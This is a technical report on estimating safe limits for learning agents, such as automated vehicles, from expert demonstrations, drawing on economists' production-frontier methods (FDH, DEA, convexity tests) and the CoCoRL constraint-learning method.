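# Estimating how far an agent may safely go beyond observed expert behaviour

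## The problem of going beyond what experts were seen to do

An agent that learns a task from experts has a record of what they did, but usually not of what else they could safely have done. This gap matters once the agent could do its job better by acting in ways the experts did not. How far it may safely go is partly an estimation problem, and economists have worked on a closely related problem since the 1950s.

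An automated vehicle is approaching a bend with a radius of 250 metres. Its developers have recordings of 200 expert drivers who took the same bend without trouble, the fastest at 66 km/h. May the vehicle take it at 70 km/h, or at 90? A driver who takes the bend at 66 km/h may be close to sliding off the road, or may be driving well within the car's limits out of habit, and the recording can look the same either way. These numbers are invented but realistic. *Validation of a driver model for energy consumption simulations of road vehicles* (2026) estimates a speed of 60 km/h for drivers in a simulator on a bend of this radius, where the legal limit was 70 km/h.

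Keeping to 66 also has drawbacks. Khan, Thorpe and Fridovich-Keil (2024) point out in *Act Natural! Projecting Autonomous System Trajectories Into Naturalistic Behavior Sets* that automated cars often drive more cautiously than people expect, and that nearby drivers may then react unexpectedly and even cause collisions.

### Agents and demonstrations

An *agent* is any system that observes its situation and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the probability of each action. A *demonstration* is a recording of expert behaviour from which an agent learns. Here, each demonstration records one driver's positions and speeds over time through the bend.

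*Imitation learning* covers the methods that reproduce a desired behaviour from demonstrations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an early success, ALVINN, a driving system from Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Its small neural network, with a single hidden layer of five units, learned to turn camera images into driving actions, and the system drove across North America. Such a system is meant to do what its teachers did, so if it copies them perfectly, it will take the bend at the speeds they chose.

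In *reinforcement learning*, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its policy to earn more reward. It needs no expert and can find ways of acting that no expert has shown. But a vehicle rewarded only for speed will discover the safe limit for a bend by exceeding it. Developers often combine the two methods by first training a policy to imitate an expert and then adjusting it to earn more reward. This second step raises the question of how far the agent may safely depart from what the expert did.

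### How economists estimate a limit nobody has seen

Firms turn inputs, such as labour and capital, into outputs. The *production frontier* is the greatest output that current technology allows for each quantity of inputs. Nobody observes it directly. Lovell, in the encyclopedia entry *Production Frontier*, compares it to the fastest time in which a human could run 100 metres. Nobody knows that time, but anyone can tell faster runners from slower ones and watch the best times improve.

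Engineers can sometimes measure efficiency against a known maximum. Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978), in *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*, cite the definition used in combustion engineering, which is the heat a device releases divided by the most its fuel could release. No such maximum is known for a school, so an analyst can at best compare schools with one another. Charnes and his co-authors called the result "relative efficiency" and described it as somewhat less satisfactory.

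The economist Michael Farrell had set out the comparison in 1957. *Economic perspectives on DEA* (Førsund, 2015) explains that an analyst can learn about a frontier from engineering knowledge of the production process or from the best practice among observed firms, and that Farrell recommended observed best practice. He plotted the inputs that each producer used per unit of output and drew the frontier through the most economical producers. A producer's efficiency was the fraction of its inputs that it would need on the frontier, so a farm scoring 0.8 could in principle produce the same crop with a fifth less of every input.

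Farrell applied the method to American agriculture, state by state, with one output and four inputs. According to Førsund and Sarafoglou (2003), in *The Tale of Two Research Communities*, he drew the boundary as close to the observations as his assumptions allowed, which made it the most pessimistic frontier he could have drawn. Simar and Wilson (2026), in *Nonparametric Models of Production*, call his paper the first formal empirical study of technical efficiency, but say it contained no statistical theory. Farrell could estimate how far a state's farms fell behind the best ones, but not how far the best ones fell short of what was possible. His successors refined the boundary with methods such as data envelopment analysis (DEA) and the free disposal hull (FDH), and much later added the statistical theory.

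No published study appears to have applied these estimators, with their statistical corrections, to expert demonstrations. This report therefore derives the link between the two, and the steps below that cite no source are part of that derivation.

### What experts do, what is possible and what is safe

The derivation starts with three sets of behaviour. The *feasible set* contains all physically possible behaviour. The *safe set* contains all behaviour that respects the safety limits, whether or not any expert has shown it. The *behaviour set* contains whatever experts do with positive probability, and the demonstrations are a sample from it. Each set has an outer edge, or *frontier*. On the bend, if only speed varies, each frontier is a top speed.

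A rough calculation shows how far apart the limits of the three sets can be. A car going round a bend of radius R at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R. On a bend of radius 250 m, the feasible set ends at about 161 km/h, assuming the tyres can supply a round 8 m/s² on a dry road. Suppose the developers adopt a ceiling of 3 m/s², which *Frequency Shaping-Based Control Framework for Reducing Motion Sickness in Autonomous Vehicles* takes from ISO 11270, an international standard for lane-keeping systems. The safe set then ends at about 99 km/h. The behaviour set ends at around 66 km/h or a little above.

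Developers who know the 3 m/s² limit from engineering hardly need expert demonstrations to find it. The problem is harder when nobody can write the limit down, such as how hard a surgical robot may pull on a thread. Developers may then have to rely mostly on the demonstrations to estimate it.

Let m be the fastest speed on record, b the edge of the behaviour set, s the edge of the safe set and f the edge of the feasible set. If experts always drive safely, then m ≤ b ≤ s ≤ f, and the room between the record and the safety limit splits into two parts:

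s − m = (b − m) + (s − b)

The part b − m, called the *shortfall*, exists only because the sample is finite. Suppose that each driver has a 1 per cent chance of coming within 1 km/h of b. The chance that none of 200 independent drivers does is 0.99 to the power 200, or about 13 per cent. With 1,000 drivers, it is about 0.004 per cent. More recordings reduce the shortfall, and statistical methods can estimate what remains.

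The part s − b is the margin experts keep between themselves and the safety limit. Recording more drivers of the same kind does not change this margin, because the new data only fill in the behaviour set. Refining a frontier estimator only improves the estimate of b.

b equals s when experts have some positive probability of acting within any distance of the safety limit, however small. Economists rely on much the same condition. Simar and Wilson assume that every observed firm lies in the feasible set with probability one, and that the density of firms is strictly positive at the frontier. They note that the second assumption can be relaxed to let the density fall to zero at the frontier, but estimates then improve more slowly as data accumulate. If no firm ever operated in a strip just inside the frontier, the estimate would settle at the strip's inner edge instead of reaching the frontier.

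Where situations vary, the condition has to hold in each of them, which is demanding, as the simulator drivers show. *Validation of a driver model for energy consumption simulations of road vehicles* covers bends with radii of 125, 175 and 250 metres, and in the fitted rule speed grows with the radius raised to the power 0.23. If drivers kept to one fixed ceiling on sideways acceleration, the power would be 0.5. By the fitted rule, a driver who takes the 250-metre bend at 60 km/h takes the 125-metre bend at about 51 km/h, and sideways acceleration rises from 1.1 to 1.6 m/s². If the true safety limit is the same acceleration on both bends, these drivers stay further from it on the gentler one, so their records are a worse guide to the limit there.

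### Experts who hold back

Drivers probably keep a margin out of habit. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, modelled a driver who pursues a desired speed and holds back only when perceived risk passes a personal threshold. The model calculates perceived risk by multiplying the danger of each object in the scene by the driver's belief that the car may end up there, then adding up the results. In this model, the behaviour set ends at the speed where perceived risk reaches the threshold, or at the desired speed if that comes first. The threshold and the desired speed are properties of the driver, not the road.

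To find realistic settings for the model, Kolekar and his co-authors had a 25-year-old volunteer drive a simulated track ten times as he normally would and ten times with the instruction to drive faster. He drove faster on the same road in the same car, so his normal speed cannot have been the limit of what he could do. One volunteer in a simulator is weak evidence about drivers in general, and his faster runs do not establish where danger begins, but they show how easily a change of instruction can move the edge of the behaviour set.

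No analysis of the recordings alone can recover the safety limit. Suppose that b is 68 km/h. The limit is 88 km/h if the boldest experts stay 20 km/h below it, and 68 km/h if they keep no margin. Both cases can generate the same recordings with the same probabilities, so no statistic computed from the recordings can distinguish them. The developers would need other information, such as a measurement of the road's grip.

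Differences among experts help somewhat, because the edge b depends on the boldest expert, not the average one. A few drivers with almost no margin would be enough to bring b up to s. But the reported habits do not look like measurements of one shared limit. *Frequency Shaping-Based Control Framework for Reducing Motion Sickness in Autonomous Vehicles* cites one study in which drivers kept their sideways acceleration within 0.2 to 0.4 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, and another in which the range was 0.3 to 0.5 g. The simulator drivers on the 250-metre bend used about 0.11 g. Roads and cars presumably differed, and speed may feel different in a simulator, but these differences are large for a quantity that is supposed to indicate the limit of safe driving.

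Habit affects where people drive as well as how fast. Khan and colleagues used drone recordings of 39 vehicles on a curved road and drew, for each instant, the smallest convex shape containing all the vehicles' positions. When a planned path left these shapes, their program replaced it with the nearest drivable path that stayed inside. At the sharpest point of the curve, the shapes covered only the outer part of the lane, because these drivers kept to the outside. Yet Kolekar and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers cut towards the inside of bends. The gap in the 39 recordings may therefore reflect how people happen to drive that road, and is weak evidence that the inner part of the lane is dangerous. Khan and colleagues wanted a vehicle that other road users find predictable, so staying within the behaviour set suits their purpose, but that set may be much smaller than the safe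 set.

Experts who stop at a legal limit leave a different pattern. On a gentler bend, with a radius of 600 metres, many drivers instructed to respect a limit of 70 km/h will drive at almost exactly 70. These data are close to ideal for a frontier estimator, since they are densest at the edge and the shortfall is almost nil. The estimator will return 70 with very little uncertainty, but this is a precise estimate of the speed limit. At that speed the sideways acceleration is only about 0.6 m/s², a fifth of the ceiling that the developers adopted.

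One warning sign is an estimated edge that stays the same when the safety limit should change. If the estimate is 70 for both a 600-metre and a 900-metre bend, the bend is probably not what limits the drivers' speed. The simulator drivers on the 250-metre bend drove at 60 under a speed limit of 70, so they were responding to the curve and not only to the law.

In the legal case, whether the two edges coincide also depends on what the developers mean by safe. If they count the speed limit as a safety limit, b equals s, because the experts drive right up to it. If they mean the speed at which the car starts to leave its lane, b is far too low. Even under the legal definition, the figure applies only to roads with the same posted limit, so the developers can learn little about a road with a limit of 90 from recordings made under a limit of 70.

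### A limit that an agent can pass

The comparison with firms fails most seriously because a vehicle can pass the frontier of the safe set, while a firm cannot pass the frontier of the feasible set. If an economist places a firm's frontier too high, a manager receives an impossible target, works towards it and misses. That may be unfair or expensive, but the firm never operates beyond the frontier. If a vehicle's developers set the limit at 110 km/h when the true safe limit is 99, the vehicle will drive at 110, and on the assumed figures it could physically reach 161.

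Farrell's tight boundary is a pessimistic estimate, so it makes firms look more efficient than they are, which an economist would like to correct. For the vehicle, the same pessimism gives some protection, and every correction that moves the estimate outwards reduces that protection.

The difference also affects what a single observation proves. In the economists' case, a firm that produced a certain output from certain inputs has shown, almost by definition, that doing so is feasible, apart from measurement errors. But a driver who took the bend at 95 km/h without crashing has not shown that 95 is safe, since a speed that causes a crash one time in fifty will usually appear safe in a single observation. Khan and colleagues say they expect their recorded drivers to be well behaved and generally safe, because people naturally avoid unsafe behaviour. That is reasonable for ordinary traffic,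 but it is an assumption about the drivers.

Incentives also differ. Lovell observes that competitive markets reward firms that operate near best practice and shrink the others, sometimes to extinction, so competition pushes firms towards the frontier that economists want to estimate. In dangerous work, training and liability push experts away from the safety limit, and a population of very careful experts is least likely to show where that limit is. Racing drivers and test pilots are exceptions, because working near the limit is part of their job. Their records would locate it better, but they are also the experts most likely to have crossed it.

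## Building a set of attainable behaviour from observations

Economists estimate a production frontier by starting with the observed firms, adding assumptions about what else must be attainable, and taking the outer edge of the smallest set that contains those firms and satisfies the assumptions. When developers apply this method to an agent, they want to estimate the set of safe behaviours, so each assumption becomes a claim that some unrecorded behaviour is safe.

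Suppose four expert drivers approach a blind crest, and each must be able to stop within the length of road they can see is clear. The input is that length in metres, and the output is speed in km/h, since more clear road makes a higher speed possible. Driver A drove at 20 km/h with 10 m of clear road, B at 36 km/h with 20 m, C at 52 km/h with 40 m, and D at 38 km/h with 30 m.

Suppose also that the car brakes at 3 m/s² and the brakes act at once. The car stops from a speed of v metres per second in v²/6 metres, so with x metres of clear road the true safe limit is √(6x) metres per second. With 30 m of clear road, the limit is about 48 km/h. The developers do not know this limit, which serves here only to check their estimates. All four drivers stayed within it.

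### Free disposability

The developers first put every demonstration into the set, which relies on every recorded drive having been safe. This yields only four isolated points, so a vehicle with 31 m of clear road would have no permitted speed.

Free disposability fills most of the gaps. It assumes that if a point is attainable, so is any point with more input or less output. Economists usually accept this readily, because a firm can leave surplus labour idle or throw away part of its product. On the road, it means that D's 38 km/h is also safe with more than 30 m of clear road, and that any lower speed is safe too. Each driver therefore contributes the whole region below and to the right of the recorded point. The union of these regions is the *free disposal hull* (FDH), which Deprins, Simar and Tulkens proposed in 1984. Its upper edge is a staircase, with a limit of 36 km/h from 20 m of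 clear road, 38 from 30 m and 52 from 40 m.

To find how far a given driver is from this edge, the developers can compute a score:

λ_FDH(x, y) = max over i with X_i ≤ x of [ min over j of (Y_ij / y_j) ]

The driver being scored has input x and amount y_j of output j, and recorded driver i has input X_i and amount Y_ij of output j. The developers take each recorded driver who had no more clear road than x, find the smallest ratio Y_ij/y_j across the outputs, and keep the largest result. They use the smallest ratio because the score raises all outputs in the same proportion, so the output with the least room to rise sets the limit. With speed as the only output, each recorded driver supplies a single ratio. For D the ratios are 20/38, 36/38 and 38/38, so the score is 1 and D is on the edge. A score of 1.2 would mean that speed could rise by 20 per cent before reaching the edge.

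Simar and Wilson's version of the formula also requires driver i to match the outputs of the driver being scored. Omitting this condition changes no score inside the hull and gives points outside the hull a score below 1, which is useful for an agent that has gone beyond its demonstrators.

### Convexity

A set is convex if every weighted average of two points in it is also in it. B and C average out at 44 km/h with 30 m of clear road, so under convexity that point is attainable, although D did only 38 with the same clear road. Adding convexity to free disposability gives the hull that economists use in data envelopment analysis (DEA). Finding its edge takes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The program chooses λ and the weights ξ_i to make λ as large as possible, subject to:

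λy ≤ Σ ξ_i Y_i

x ≥ Σ ξ_i X_i

Σ ξ_i = 1, with every ξ_i ≥ 0

The weights blend the recorded drivers into a composite driver. The composite may use no more clear road than x, and λ is its speed divided by the speed y of the driver being scored. For D, the best composite is half B and half C, so λ is 44/38, or about 1.16. If each weight must be 0 or 1, the composite is a single recorded driver, and the program gives the FDH score again.

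The reciprocal of λ is the *output distance function*, which the economist Ronald Shephard introduced. When speed is the only output, it is the agent's speed divided by the highest speed in the set for the same clear road. It is below 1 inside the set, 1 on the frontier and above 1 outside.

Suppose an agent drives at 47 km/h with 30 m of clear road. Its distance from the DEA hull is 47/44, or 1.07, and its distance from the FDH hull is 47/38, or 1.24, so it is outside both. Its distance from the true braking limit is 0.97. The car would stop in 28.4 m, so the agent is only just safe. A delay of about 0.12 seconds before the brakes act would use up the remaining 1.6 m.

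Simar and Wilson (1999), in *Performance of the Bootstrap for DEA Estimators and Iterating the Principle*, consider a researcher who has data on every firm in an industry. They see no reason why a new firm could not do better than the hull of the existing ones. Similarly, an agent outside the hull has gone beyond the evidence, but not necessarily beyond the safe limit.

Distance can also be measured in other directions. The input version measures how much clear road the agent would need at its present speed to be inside the hull, as a multiple of what it has. The DEA hull reaches 47 km/h at 33.75 m, so the agent's input score is 1.125, meaning it would need an eighth more clear road. To be inside the FDH hull, it would need C's 40 m, which is a third more. Simar and Wilson (1995), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Efficiency Scores*, interpret scores above 1 in this way and note that the score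 does not exist for an output greater than any observed. Here that limit is 52 km/h, above which no amount of extra road would bring the agent inside either hull.

A more general version, the *directional distance function*, is the largest β for which the point (x − βg_x, y + βg_y) is still in the set, where the analyst chooses the direction (g_x, g_y). If clear road stays fixed and speed changes in steps of 1 km/h, the agent's β is −3 for the DEA hull, because it would have to slow by 3 km/h to get back inside. This is easier to read than a ratio, but it depends on the units.

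### Returns to scale

A technology has *constant returns to scale* if multiplying all inputs by some factor allows all outputs to be multiplied by the same factor. The original DEA of Charnes and colleagues (1978) assumed constant returns. *Some Models for Estimating Technical and Scale Inefficiencies in Data Envelopment Analysis* (Banker, Charnes and Cooper, 1984) introduced a variable that shows whether a firm operates under increasing, constant or decreasing returns. In the linear program above, requiring the weights to add up to 1 lets returns vary, and dropping this condition imposes constant returns.

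In the driving example, dropping it is dangerous. Driver A drove at 2 km/h per metre of clear road, the highest ratio of the four, so under constant returns 60 km/h is attainable with 30 m. At that speed the car needs 46 m to stop, so it would still be doing about 36 km/h at the end of the clear road. The table gives the limits in km/h for several lengths of clear road.

| Clear road | FDH | DEA | DEA with constant returns | True braking limit |
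|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 20 | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| 20 m | 36 | 36 | 40 | 39 |
| 30 m | 38 | 44 | 60 | 48 |
| 40 m | 52 | 52 | 80 | 56 |
| 60 m | 52 | 52 | 120 | 68 |

But stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If both speed and clear road double, the car needs four times the distance and has only twice as much. Halving both is safe because the car then needs a quarter of the distance and has half. The developers could therefore let the weights add up to 1 or less. Simar and Wilson explain in their 1995 paper that this adds the origin to the set and implies decreasing returns. The limit at 30 m would stay at 44 km/h. At 5 m, where neither hull in the table gives a limit, it would be 10 km/h, about half the speed that is actually safe.

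Whether returns are constant also depends on what the developers choose to record. If the output is the square of speed, the braking limit rises in proportion to clear road, so constant returns hold. C then has the best ratio, and the limit at 30 m is about 45 km/h, which is slightly above the DEA limit but still safe. This works only because the brakes act at once, and with a delay before braking, scaling down from C's record would no longer be reliably safe.

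### Why economists take the smallest set

Many sets contain the four drivers and satisfy free disposability and convexity. One is the whole graph, which includes driving at 200 km/h with 5 m of clear road. Banker and his co-authors proposed the *minimum extrapolation principle*, which is to take the smallest such set. *Using Dominance in Forming DEA Models* (Chambers, Fare and Jaenicke, 1994) notes that the principle also requires using every observation.

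The FDH hull is the smallest set under free disposability. Any set that contains D and satisfies the assumption must contain everything below and to the right of D, and the same goes for the other drivers. The union of those regions already satisfies the assumption. Zhou and Kuosmanen (2024), in *Axiomatic modeling of fixed proportion technologies*, credit the economist Sydney Afriat with the first proofs for a single output, in 1972. They covered free disposability alone, free disposability with convexity, and both with constant returns.

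If the safe set contains every demonstration and satisfies all the assumptions, it is one of the candidates, so the smallest candidate, the hull, must lie inside it. An agent that stays within the hull is therefore safe, however few demonstrations there are. In the braking example, the two hulls without constant returns lie inside the safe set, and their limits are below the true one in every row of the table.

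But the set is smallest only under the assumptions, and each assumption is itself an extrapolation. No recorded driver with 30 m or less of clear road exceeded 38 km/h. The increase to 44 km/h comes entirely from assuming convexity, and the increase to 60 km/h from assuming constant returns. If any assumption is false, the guarantee fails, even with more demonstrations.

Zhou and Kuosmanen simulated firms whose output depended on the scarcer of two inputs, so that neither could replace the other, and compared estimated efficiency scores with the true ones. With 30 firms and the lowest level of inefficiency, the mean squared error was 0.0076 for standard DEA and 0.0035 when they added the correct assumption that the inputs could not replace each other. A method that in effect assumed perfect substitution had an error of 0.0619. With 1,000 firms, the first two errors were close to zero, while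 the error from the false assumption rose to 0.0732.

### When slower is not safer

Free disposability is plausible at the blind crest, since a driver who slows down there can stop more easily. It fails on a motorway slip road, because a car that joins fast traffic at 40 km/h may be in more danger than one that joins at 90 km/h. A free disposal hull built from recordings of safe merging would still include speeds of 40 km/h and even 10 km/h.

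Economists recognise similar exceptions. Simar and Wilson (1999) mention pollution, which a factory may be unable to change freely while everything else stays the same. Extra input can also do harm, as when too many workers get in each other's way. Economists call this congestion. *Nonparametric Production Technologies with Weakly Disposable Inputs* develops hulls based on a weaker assumption about inputs, so that analysts can measure how much of a firm's inefficiency comes from congestion.

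Dropping the assumption of free disposability altogether restricts the agent too much. The convex hull of the four drivers runs only from 38 to 44 km/h at 30 m, so an agent could not even slow to 37. A better remedy for the slip road is to estimate a lower frontier as well, which limits how slowly the agent may drive. The agent then has to stay between two limits, and the developers need recordings of safe drivers near both.

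### When the average of two safe actions is unsafe

At the crest, the safe set is convex. The braking limit rises with the length of clear road but flattens as it rises, so the straight line between two safe points stays below it. Other limits steepen as they rise, so the line between two safe points can pass above them. Suppose the load that a sheet of ice can bear grows with the square of its thickness, and 10 cm bears 0.4 tonnes. Then 30 cm bears 3.6 tonnes, and averaging these two safe points puts 2 tonnes on 20 cm of ice, which can bear only 1.6.

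Economists often justify convexity by dividing time between processes. A factory that runs one process for half the month and another for the other half uses the average of their inputs and produces the average of their outputs. Chen, Kerstens and Zhao (2026), in *Testing Cost Function Convexity under Nonconvex Variable Returns-to-Scale Technologies*, point out that this reasoning can fail when switching between processes requires setup time. It has a more basic problem for an agent such as a vehicle, which has to be safe at every moment, whereas monthly output adds up over time. A vehicle that drives like B for half an hour and like C for the other half averages 44 km/h and 30 m of clear road, but it has never driven at 44 km/h with 30 m clear. Limits on expected cost are an exception, because averaging over policies is legitimate there.

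Convexity fails most clearly around obstacles. Suppose a crate is lying in the middle of a lane. One expert passes it 2 m to the left and another 2 m to the right, both safely, but the average of their paths goes through the crate. The convex shapes that Khan and colleagues drew around recorded positions would include the crate if drivers had passed it on both sides.

The FDH hull does not solve this problem, because it relies on free disposability, which makes no sense for position across the lane. Position is neither an input nor an output, and being further left is not better or worse in itself. The developers could build a separate hull for each side. They could also change the variables, which can matter as much as the choice of estimator. If they recorded clearance from the crate instead of position, both experts would have 2 m, and so would their average.

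### Testing convexity

Analysts can check convexity against data, but many just assume it. Kneip, Simar and Wilson (2013), in *Testing Hypotheses in Nonparametric Models of Production*, observe that practitioners use DEA far more often than FDH, and so accept convexity at least implicitly. Their test compares the average efficiency scores from the two methods. If the true set is convex, both averages approach the same value as data accumulate. If it is not, the DEA frontier stays too far out, and firms look less efficient under DEA than under FDH.

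The analyst splits the sample at random and applies DEA to one part and FDH to the other, because scores computed from the same sample are too closely related for the usual statistics to work. Each average score is then corrected for the shortfall of its hull. The difference between the corrected averages, divided by its standard error, follows a normal distribution in large samples if the set is convex. FDH needs more data for the same precision, so it gets the larger part. With one input, one output and 200 drivers, the rule in Simar and Wilson's survey would give about 44 drivers to DEA and 156 to FDH.

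The verdict can change with the random split, so Simar and Wilson recommend using at least a thousand splits and combining them with a simple rule. For a test at the 5 per cent level, the analyst rejects convexity if more than 5 per cent of the splits have a p-value below 0.0025 (0.05 squared). If the set is convex, about 0.25 per cent of splits should have such low values on average, so their share can exceed 5 per cent in at most one sample out of twenty, even though the splits overlap. A similar test compares DEA with and without constant returns.

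Economists who have run these tests have often rejected convexity. Chen and colleagues rejected it for 322 American banks, using data from 1986 on three inputs and five outputs. DEA rated 90 of the banks as efficient and FDH rated 314. Part of that gap arises because few banks beat another on all eight variables, but the formal test, which corrects for shortfall, also rejected convexity. Chen and colleagues also list rejections for Swedish dairy farms, Belgian railway control centres, British independent schools and several other sectors. Because the list includes only rejections, it does not show how often convexity holds, but it does show that developers should not assume convexity by default.

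For demonstrations, the test applies to the behaviour set, because the recordings come from it. If this set is convex, every average of expert actions is something experts also do, so the averages are safe as long as experts always act safely. A result rejecting convexity is harder to interpret, because experts may avoid some safe behaviour out of habit.

Failing to reject convexity is also weak evidence that it holds. The test compares averages over the whole sample, so a small dangerous region that affects a few drives in a thousand would barely change the result. And since both DEA and FDH rely on free disposability, the test does not apply to position across the lane. Developers would have to find the crate another way, such as with a map or the vehicle's sensors.

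## Learning a safe set from safe demonstrations

Machine-learning researchers have arrived at nearly the same hull as DEA, starting from demonstrations instead of firms. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) draw a convex hull around safe demonstrations and let an agent pursue a new goal anywhere inside it. Their method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), does not correct for the shortfall. Convexity is much easier to defend in CoCoRL than in DEA, because each point is the average behaviour of one policy over many runs rather than a single firm.

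### Limits on expected cost

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of an agent that acts over time. At each step the agent observes a state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds cost functions c_j(s, a), each with a threshold ξ_j. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping every expected total cost within its threshold:

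J_j(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c_j(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ ξ_j

Here π is the policy, E is the average over the runs the policy could produce, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

If the costs are unknown, the developers first describe each step by a list of numbers called *features*. The driving tests of Lindner and colleagues use four, which record whether the car is speeding, too close to another vehicle, in a collision or off the road. Each is 1 if so and 0 if not. A policy's *feature expectations* are the expected discounted totals of these numbers:

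f(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t f(s_t, a_t) ]

Multiplying a total by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted share of time, such as being too close 10 per cent of the time.

CoCoRL assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of the features, c_j = φ_j · f, with unknown weights φ_j. Then J_j(π) = φ_j · f(π), so policies with the same feature expectations have the same costs, whatever the weights.

### From demonstrations to constraints

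Suppose only two features matter. Driver P spends 2 per cent of the time too close to other cars and 12 per cent speeding, Q spends 10 and 4 per cent, and R spends 12 and 14 per cent. All three stay within the unknown cost limits. An agent tosses a coin before each trip and drives like P or like Q for the whole trip. On average it spends 6 per cent of the time too close and 8 per cent speeding, and each of its expected costs is halfway between P's and Q's. Since neither driver exceeds any limit, the agent doesn't either. The same argument works for any number of drivers, chosen with any probabilities. Every policy whose feature expectations lie in the triangle PQR is therefore safe, even if it never imitates any of the three.

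Each side of the triangle corresponds to a linear inequality. If x is the percentage of time spent too close and y the percentage spent speeding, the side QR gives 5x − y ≤ 46. CoCoRL turns each inequality into a cost function with a threshold, and a standard CMDP algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest return under a new reward. The developers don't need to know what the original drivers were trying to achieve.

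The crate in the lane shows that whether the hull excludes unsafe policies depends on the features. Suppose the only feature is position across the lane, and one expert passes the crate at −2 m and the other at +2 m. A policy that tosses a coin to choose between these two routes never hits the crate, and its average position is 0. A policy that drives straight through the crate has the same average position, so it is also inside the hull. The assumption that cost is a weighted sum of the features fails here, because the cost of hitting a crate is not a weighted sum of positions. If the developers add collisions as a feature, both experts score 0 on it and the policy that hits the crate falls outside the hull.

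### Why no larger set is guaranteed safe

Suppose an agent could finish its trips sooner by spending 15 per cent of the time too close and 10 per cent speeding. This point is outside the triangle. It may well be safe, for instance if the true limits are 20 per cent for each feature. But the recordings cannot rule out that the true limits are the three sides of the triangle, in which case all three drivers were safe and the agent would not be.

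Lindner and colleagues prove in general that, for any policy outside the hull, there are constraints that fit all the demonstrations and forbid that policy. The hull is therefore *maximal*, meaning the largest set that developers can guarantee to be safe without further assumptions. For economists, the same hull was the smallest set that their assumptions allowed. Guaranteeing that a step outside the hull is safe requires information from another source.

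That information can be modest, because the proof allows even absurd constraints. A policy that spends 4 per cent of the time too close and 4 per cent speeding matches Q on speeding and does better on distance, yet it is outside the triangle. The side PQ requires x + y ≥ 14, so the constraint that excludes this policy requires the two kinds of bad driving to total at least 14 per cent. Developers who know that both features only do harm can rule out such constraints by requiring every weight in φ_j to be zero or positive. This is free disposability applied to costs. The set then also includes every policy that has no more of any harmful feature than some policy in the hull, and it is still safe.

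### Averages and single runs

CoCoRL guarantees safety on average across runs, not in each run. In the driving tests of Lindner and colleagues, a safe policy may spend up to 5 per cent of steps in collision, 10 per cent off the road, 20 per cent speeding and 20 per cent too close. A policy that spends half its steps in collision in one run out of ten, and none in the other nine, still meets the collision limit.

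A threshold of zero is an exception because costs of this kind are never negative. If the average is zero, the cost is zero in every run, apart from events of probability zero. So if no demonstrator's policy ever leads to a collision, no mixture of their policies does either. But recordings cannot prove that the average is exactly zero. Even 200 independent runs without a collision are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a policy that collides in 1.5 per cent of runs.

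The other feature expectations are estimates too. Suppose there are 200 drivers and four limits, and the developers want 95 per cent confidence that no driver's cost is underestimated by more than one percentage point. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, they need about 48,000 runs per driver, or about 1,900 if they allow an error of five points. These are worst-case figures, and rare events need fewer runs, but a real driver may have contributed only one. Lindner and colleagues prove a similar bound. They also describe a more cautious *guaranteed hull*, which keeps only the points that would lie in the hull for any true feature expectations within the margins of error. This hull can be empty when there are few runs per driver.

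### Tests in simulation

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL in 10-by-10 gridworlds, which are simulated boards where an agent moves from cell to cell. Each had 20 goal cells that gave reward and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited amount. They ran 100 random versions in each of three settings. In the first, the goals came from the same distribution as in the demonstrations. In the second, the goals moved. In the third, the dynamics changed. The agent took a random action one time in five during the demonstrations but always moved as intended during the test. CoCoRL returned safe policies in all three settings and approached the best safe reward as it received more demonstrations.

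CoCoRL was compared with an idealised imitator, which stored every demonstrator's policy exactly and used the one that had the highest return under the new reward. The two did equally well in the first two settings. This is expected, because if the reward is also a weighted sum of the features in the hull, the best point in the hull is always a corner, and every corner is a demonstrator. CoCoRL then can do no better than the best demonstrator. In the third setting the imitator became unsafe, because the same actions had different consequences.

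The driving tests, set at a simulated four-way intersection, gave the agent more freedom because Lindner and colleagues built the hull from only the four safety features and left the choice of route open. In one test the demonstrators turned left or right and the agent had to go straight on. It learned to do so safely, while the imitator failed. In another, the demonstrations came from traffic with defensive drivers and the agent had to cope with aggressive ones. Every policy CoCoRL found inside the hull was safe, but the method needed about 200 demonstrations to reach a high reward. When the optimiser found no policy inside the hull, the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection, which was safe but earned no reward.

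These tests used synthetic drivers and only five random seeds, and the true costs were weighted sums of the chosen features, as the method assumes. They show that the method can be useful when its assumptions hold, but they are not evidence that the assumptions hold for human drivers.

The methods that did worst used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Lindner and colleagues tried three versions, one of which was given the demonstrators' rewards and had to learn only a shared penalty for unsafe behaviour. At the intersection, all three mostly avoided crashes but violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. They also broke the limits in the gridworlds, although two eventually became safe on unchanged boards, with a lower reward.

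For example, suppose a delivery driver can use two streets, and neither may carry more than half of the trips. The only safe policy is to choose between them at random with equal probability. A reward that makes this policy optimal must value both streets equally, but then always using the same street is also optimal, even though it breaks the limit. A reward can rank one action above another, but it cannot represent that a quota has been used up.

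Lindner and colleagues also prove that, with enough demonstrations, the agent loses no reward by staying in the hull if the demonstrators are optimal or nearly so. For nearly optimal demonstrators, the proof assumes that the probability of a policy grows with e to the power β times its reward. With four features, a discount factor of 0.9 and β = 1, the formula requires more than 10¹⁷ demonstrations. A few hundred may be enough in practice, as they were at the intersection, but developers cannot use the theorem to determine when they have enough.

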